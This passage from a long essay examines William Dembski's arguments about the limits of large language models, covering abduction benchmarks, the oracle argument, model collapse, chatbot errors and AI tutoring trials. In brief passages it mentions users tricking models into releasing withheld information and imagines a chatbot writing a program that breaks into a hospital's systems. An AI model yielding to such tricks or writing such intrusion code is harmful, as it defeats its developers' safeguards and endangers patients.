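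But "no one knows how to program it" rules out only writing the rules by hand. LLM developers trained networks on text, and the networks gained some skill at explaining things without anyone writing rules for finding explanations. In *After AI*, a 2026 post on his Substack, Larson concedes that AI has answered the hard language questions his book posed. He now complains that people learned nothing from this about their own intelligence. The post doesn't mention abduction.

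Dembski's review had also treated Winograd schemas as beyond machines. In these language questions, the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Dembski wrote in 2021 that machines did no better than chance on them, but a language model had already scored about 90 percent on the standard set in 2019.

After the operating-room question in September 2023, Dembski wrote that ChatGPT seemed to have "a handle on" inference to the best explanation. But the difficulty he had described in 2021 was finding the relevant explanations, and only the hiccups story tested whether ChatGPT could do that.

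Researchers now test separately how well models choose an explanation and how well they propose one. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey that includes new experiments, tested models on medical diagnosis and other tasks. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLMs on 27 sets of problems. In one set, ART, models must work out what happened between two events. Another, e-CARE, contains questions about everyday causes.

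| Test | Models | Choosing an explanation | Proposing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (right disease in top three) | GPT-5.4 | 98.7% | 63.0% |
| ART | Average of those tested | 84.5% | 38.2% |
| e-CARE | Average of those tested | 82.8% | 47.5% |

The gap is probably real, but the ART figures exaggerate it. *AbductionBench* uses another LLM to compare each proposed explanation with a single reference answer, so a good explanation that differs from the reference can be marked wrong. When explanations were compared side by side in the survey, GPT-5.4's beat the human-written ones 71.3 percent of the time. Models have also become much better at choosing between explanations. In *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), which introduced ART, the best model scored 68.9 percent and people scored 91.4. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 94 percent on the 50 ART problems in *AbductionBench*.

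The models did much worse at revising their answers. One task in *AbductionBench* gives the model evidence about a group of hackers in four to six instalments, and the model names a culprit after each. In 78.5 percent of 400 runs, the model never changed its answer, and only seven runs began with a wrong answer and ended with the right one. This fits the view of Floridi and colleagues that LLMs produce explanations without checking them. But the test ran with the models' built-in reasoning off or at its minimum, and it left out the strongest current models, so it may be weak evidence about those models.

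Floridi and colleagues would say that all of this only appears to be abduction. But Dembski claimed in 2021 that computers couldn't sift through possible explanations and find the relevant ones. They now do this often enough to refute that claim, though less reliably than they choose one from a list.

### What a failure can prove

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a better account of such failures in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. AI systems do very well at some problems and fail at others that look just as easy. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's are a bit small. The answer is 190, because the small kiwis still count. Adding irrelevant details like this one made several models do much worse.

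In people, one skill is often a good guide to similar skills. Someone who can't count the words in a sentence probably can't do much else with numbers. Mitchell argues that this doesn't hold for AI. If she is right, Dembski's first argument about ChatGPT relies on a rule of thumb that works only for people.

His September successes need the same caution, since a system can be right for the wrong reasons. Thrush and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sentence stating that the digit 1 appears in it "1 plus one times". GPT-4 correctly called it true, but it had counted one digit and the word "one", when the digit appears twice. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports Mitchell's proposal to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, and mentions a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. The horse, Clever Hans, was reading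 his questioners' body language, a much subtler cue than Dembski's "hiccups" hint.

Mitchell concludes that if these systems contain models of the world, those models are not like ours. This claim is weaker than Dembski's, and the evidence supports it much better. It is also compatible with a non-human kind of competence. Even Sutskever, who credits LLMs with some understanding, says they generalize "dramatically worse than people".

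A failed puzzle shows that a particular model fails at a particular time. To show that no machine can succeed, Dembski would need an argument about something that all machines have in common. Searle and Lucas at least tried to give one. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that AI must fall short only if some essential part of cognition is impossible to compute, and that nobody has produced a generally accepted argument that any part is, though he allows that conscious experience may be an exception. That doesn't prove that machines will succeed. But Thagard's forecast of centuries and Dembski's "likely never" are both good reasons to distrust forecasts based on what current models can't do.

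### Understanding, ability and harm

Even if Searle is right and no LLM understands anything, it doesn't follow that LLMs are limited in what they can do, because the person in his Chinese room answers every question perfectly. Searle argued that programs don't have minds, but he didn't deny that they can behave intelligently. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player, though hardly anyone thinks they understand chess as a grandmaster does.

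People also use "understanding" in a more practical sense, to mean the ability to apply what one knows to unfamiliar cases. Lacking this ability does limit a system, as the kiwi problem shows. But the ability comes in degrees, tests can measure it, and training can improve it, so a system's lack of it doesn't support the idea of a permanent barrier.

The harm a system can do depends on its abilities and on what people let it control. If a chatbot writes a program that breaks into a hospital's computers, the damage is the same whether or not the chatbot knows what a hospital is. Mitchell notes that users can trick models into giving out information their developers trained them to withhold. This works even if the model doesn't understand the information. Poor understanding in the practical sense can make things worse, since a system may misread an instruction and carry it out anyway. Rapaport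 makes a similar point about everyday use, arguing that taking a chatbot's answers at face value is equally dangerous whether or not the chatbot is intelligent.

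## What limits does he still see, and how does he use chatbots?

ChatGPT passed most of Dembski's puzzles in September 2023, but he still held that human intelligence is qualitatively different and that machines cannot be conscious. No puzzle result could count against the claim about consciousness, since a machine could answer every question correctly without feeling anything.

Dembski gave his reasons a few months later in *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*. He describes a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can carry out any computation. Its head moves along a tape of zeros and ones, changing one square at a time by fixed rules. Dembski asks where the consciousness would be. He then imagines a world of people opening and closing doors, where an open door stands for one and a closed door for zero. With enough doors, they could run any program, including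 one that supposedly amounts to a person. He thinks it "bonkers" to suppose that the doors could share a glass of wine with a loved one.

Many people share this intuition, but a brain examined one neuron at a time seems just as unlikely to be conscious, since no single neuron enjoys the wine. Dembski would agree, because he doesn't believe that matter alone explains human consciousness. So the doors give him no separate reason to think that people differ from machines. He thinks they differ because he believes a person is more than a physical mechanism.

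Dembski begins the essay by defining AGI by cognitive ability alone, but he later says that it would also require consciousness. Tests could show whether a machine meets the first definition, but no list of achievements would be enough to show that it meets the second. He also predicts that AI will never reach AGI but that people will fake it, and he cites a computer-generated video of a robot playing table tennis that has more than 100 million views. Such fakes exist, but anyone who expects them in advance can also dismiss a real success as a fake.

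### The oracle argument

The essay's oracle argument is easier to test. In computer science, an oracle is an outside source that gives a program information it doesn't produce for itself. Dembski says that people are the oracles for LLMs. His argument, which Evolution News also ran in early 2024, goes roughly like this:

1. A neural network works in a space with a fixed, finite number of dimensions.
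2. Its outputs only combine what that space already contains, so it can't produce anything fundamentally new.
3. If it trains on its own output, it recycles the same material and gets worse.
4. It therefore needs people to keep supplying new information.
5. AGI would have to leave people behind and improve by itself, so these systems can't become AGI.

Dembski claims that even a finished LLM needs "continual propping up" from human intelligence. He expressly sets aside the undisputed point that people built LLMs and wrote most of their training text.

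Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. A sheet of paper has only two dimensions, yet it has room for any drawing that nobody has made. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write 50,000^1,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each. Nearly all of them are nonsense, so the model has to find the good ones, and the number of dimensions doesn't determine whether it can.

Dembski adds that the combinations are "convex", meaning weighted averages, and that they therefore converge on "a point of mediocrity". The model's next-token probabilities do form a convex set, because they are never negative and always add up to one. But a convex set can have corners as well as a centre, as a triangle does, and a point moves to the centre only if something keeps averaging it. The network as a whole does not compute an average either, since its designers put nonlinear functions between the layers.

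He has since relied more on a result he calls conservation of information. Suppose a blind search has one chance in a million of finding its target, and a better method has one chance in ten. Dembski and Robert Marks argue that all possible methods do no better on average than blind search. If so, at most one method in 100,000 can be as good as the better one, and finding one is itself a hard search. Dembski told Intelligent Design the Future that this fundamentally limits the creativity of LLMs. He goes further in *What We Can Learn About Schooling From Baseball* (Mind Matters, 2025), saying conservation of information proves that computers can never output the new information AGI needs.

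The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to people as much as to computers. It shows that a good method must have a source, which can be experience or feedback.

Dembski sees that people might have an oracle problem too. He answers that people are like radios, which play music they didn't compose, and that physics leaves room for information from "transcendent sources". His examples include the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who saw the solution to a problem as he stepped onto an omnibus. Poincaré himself took such flashes as a sign of long unconscious work. Without the transcendent source, Dembski's argument rules out human creativity as well as machine creativity.

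### Model collapse

The evidence for step 3 is better. Dembski quotes the abstract of *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), in which Shumailov and colleagues named model collapse. When a model is trained on another model's output, rare material disappears first, because a limited sample often misses it and the next model isn't trained on it. The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. But when each generation's training data also included a tenth of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

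Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of training models on synthetic (model-generated) data. Models got worse when each round's output replaced the earlier data, but they didn't collapse when it was added to all the earlier data. A simple linear model shows why. If each round replaces the data, the error after n rounds is n times the error after the first. If the data accumulate, the error is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times the first error, a multiple that stays below π²/6, or about 1.64.

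This undermines step 4. Real data prevents the collapse even if the same text is reused in every round. Dembski could still fairly ask where improvement would come from, since avoiding collapse is not the same as improving.

Dembski's own essay contains a counterexample to the idea that a system always gets worse when trained on its own output. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became superb at chess, shogi and Go by playing millions of games against itself. Dembski replies elsewhere in the essay that board games are easy to represent in a computer and have a clear measure of success. He is right, and this explains why the program improved, because each win or loss gave it new information. But the rules of the game supplied that information, without a person judging the moves.

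### New mathematics from AI

Mathematics has a similar check, because a computer can verify each step of a formal proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard. This means that no fast method can do it unless a whole class of hard problems also has fast solutions. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

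People supplied the training and the problem, as Dembski could point out, but he had already set the training aside, and a problem doesn't contain its own solution. Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the same problem, called the construction completely new. Dembski could also say that the proof was implicit in the axioms, but that is true of every proof that people find.

The proof therefore refutes step 2 in any ordinary sense of "new". It doesn't show that AI can keep improving without people, which Dembski requires of AGI. That part of his conclusion is still open, but the oracle argument is no longer a good reason to believe it.

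### AGI as an idol

Dembski sees danger in believing in AGI. Many people who worry about AGI fear that it will escape human control, a prospect he calls a "pipedream". His essay retells a passage from Isaiah in which a craftsman fells a tree, burns part of it for warmth and carves the rest into a god. He argues that people who expect AGI make the same mistake, because they revere something they made and come to see themselves as mere machines. He quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI calling AGI a "magic intelligence in the sky" and cites reports of staff chanting "Feel the AGI!"

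Some of this enthusiasm sounds religious, but people can be foolish about a technology that works. If AGI is possible, expecting it is a forecast rather than idolatry. Dembski asks what would follow if AGI arrived, then drops the question because he sees no evidence that it will.

His warning about machines that nobody can overrule is more useful. He gives the example of the DAO, an investment fund that ran automatically on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. A hacker drained it of 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million. This example also counts against his relaxed view of losing control, because it shows that a system can do great harm without being anywhere near AGI, let alone conscious.

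As modest remedies, he suggests that people put human company before machines and that schools teach them to stay in charge of their tools. He points to chess, where the number of grandmasters has grown from about 80 in 1972 to nearly 2,000 even though computers beat everyone.

### Verify, then trust

In April 2024, Dembski described at Mind Matters how he had asked GPT-4 for 25 cases of academic research misconduct since 2000. Seven of the people it named were plainly innocent or had no good evidence against them, and one of those seven had accused somebody else. On another occasion, he asked for the scariest buildings on college campuses. GPT-4 listed about forty and repeatedly described them as gothic, including many that weren't.

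The misconduct list is a more useful test than his puzzles because mistakes of that kind can ruin reputations, but it was only one list from one model. He concluded, "Verify first and only then trust", and repeated the advice on the podcast. He had learned this after believing a chatbot and rushing something "egregiously wrong" onto one of his websites.

He also called checking one LLM with another a "fool's errand." To show this, he asked Google's Gemini whether he was a legitimate scientist, and it answered that most scientists consider his work on intelligent design pseudoscience. GPT-4 endorsed that assessment. But Gemini had accurately described what most scientists think, so GPT-4's agreement doesn't show that the check failed.

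By July 2025 he was less sure, and wondered whether three chatbots could reduce their error rate by checking each other. If each is wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of the three will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 10 percent. Since chatbots are trained on much of the same text, the true figure is probably in between.

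The April essay also makes the deeper complaint that LLMs have "no substantive connection to truth". Dembski might know that Allan stole Betty's purse because he saw it happen, while an LLM has only words. But a historian also has only words about the Battle of Hastings and can still know who won. When discussing the complaint on the podcast, Dembski said he would "back off on that a bit", because much of what the models learn from is true.

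Dembski told Intelligent Design the Future that he mostly uses chatbots as a "universal synonym finder", to suggest new wordings for clumsy sentences. In Mind Matters' *Anti-AI Absolutism* (2026), he says he also uses them to summarize long opinion pieces and to find people whose names he has forgotten. A chatbot can often find an author even if he says the book was about hell when it was about heaven. These uses suit a tool that is often right but sometimes badly wrong, because he can judge a sentence by reading it and will often recognize a name once he sees it.

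### Asking for a proponent's view

ChatGPT's answers to Dembski's questions about intelligent design (ID) are harder to check. In the comments on the Substack post for which ChatGPT had defended ID as a proponent would, Dembski took some credit for the prompt and said the result gave "the impression of significant competence in understanding ID". This was more generous than his 2023 description of ChatGPT as a big Chinese room.

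Caplan, the economist who had tried ChatGPT on his midterm, has proposed an "ideological Turing test". People pass it if they can state an opponent's view so well that nobody can tell they don't hold it. ChatGPT seems to have passed, as a good defence lawyer with a guilty client would.

One reader asked whether programmers had built in ChatGPT's hostility to intelligent design. Dembski asked ChatGPT, which replied that its training encourages it to reflect the balance of credible mainstream sources. This is plausible, but ChatGPT can't consult a record of its training, so its explanation needs checking like any other answer.

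In the same comments, a critic used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help write a statistical argument against ID. The argument was that a theory which makes every observation equally likely predicts nothing, so evidence can't accumulate in its favour. Dembski pointed to the statistical case in the second edition of *The Design Inference* and asked, "Where would you be without Claude?" The critic answered that he would have written essentially the same thing half a day later. He was right that a chatbot's help doesn't make an argument better or worse, and the same is true of ChatGPT's defence of ID.

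### Chatbots in schools

Dembski is most hopeful about education. *A Non-Transhumanist Vision for AI in Education* (Dembski, 2025), a Substack essay from October, grew out of the preface to a book on Jaime Escalante, who turned a failing mathematics programme at a poor Los Angeles school into one of the country's best. Dembski wants students to train with AI and then show what they can do without it, as chess players do, and he rejects both letting them cheat with AI and banning it. He thinks that once the lessons are set up, an adult who knows less than a teacher could supervise much of the work. His ten suggested uses include losing a foreign accent, learning to write counterpoint, and practising debate and empathy.

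His evidence is thin. Mind Matters' *How AI Could Create Vast Increases in Learning Efficiency* (2025) repeats a claim that students at Alpha School, a private chain, advance 2.6 times as fast as their peers on national tests with two hours of academic work a day. Most campuses charge $40,000 to $75,000 a year, according to Scientific American, so the families are not typical, and Dembski cites no comparison with similar children elsewhere. The school also does not support the use of chatbots. Its article *Alpha Bans ChatGPT in Academics. Here’s Why* explains that it uses purpose-built AI tutors instead.

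In Mind Matters' *Why Do Chatbots Lead Learners Astray?* (2025), Doug Smith, the software engineer who answered the essay, attacks the comparison with chess. He argues that chess programs are built to play chess, while companies design chatbots to win people's trust and keep them talking. He also doubts that students will keep checking the answers, because they will tire while the chatbot keeps producing more. In another Mind Matters article, *The serious limitations on what AI can do in education* (2025), he allows that narrow speech software might help with accents, but he rejects chatbots for creative writing because "Writing is thinking." He is most alarmed by Dembski's idea of a ring-like device to track students' brain states, which he compares to the headbands that some Chinese schools have used.

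Dembski replies in "Anti-AI Absolutism" that he never called chatbots trustworthy. He had just asked ChatGPT for the chapter titles of Smith's book, and it got every one wrong. Like Smith, he dislikes chatbots as companions, and he wants students to do some of their writing and mathematics without AI. He concedes that the Chinese headbands seem to reward sitting still rather than learning, though he would like researchers to try something gentler.

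The two men disagree most sharply over a dilemma that Smith takes from the economist Gary Smith, which is that you don't need an LLM if you know the answer and can't trust one if you don't. Dembski answers that a reply can jog your memory, and that you can check it if it doesn't. He adds that a dictionary doesn't understand words either, and that an LLM's knowledge is likewise "instrumental" and not "metaphysical". This is a good answer for Dembski, who has two doctorates and decades of reading to draw on, but a weaker one for a 12-year-old, who has less to remember and may not know what to check.

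Research on how AI affects school students was "still extremely limited" in late 2025, according to a Stanford report quoted by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado. Three randomized trials reported in 2026, by Google DeepMind in June, Oreopoulos and Low in August, and Liu and colleagues in October, point in different directions:

| Trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
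| Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* | Eight weeks of teacher-led use of a Gemini tutor | Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress |
| Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away* | Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools | Small gains, similar to those without the AI tutor |
| Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* | Courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university | Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations |

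The Sierra Leone result fits Dembski's view that AI can help under supervision, although teachers led those sessions and the stronger students gained most. In Tennessee, students seldom used the tutor, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of regular use. The university result is the kind of harm Smith fears. The trials differ too much in age, subject and software to show that supervision made the difference. A trial that gave similar classes the same tutor, with and without a teacher in charge, would test Dembski's proposal more directly.
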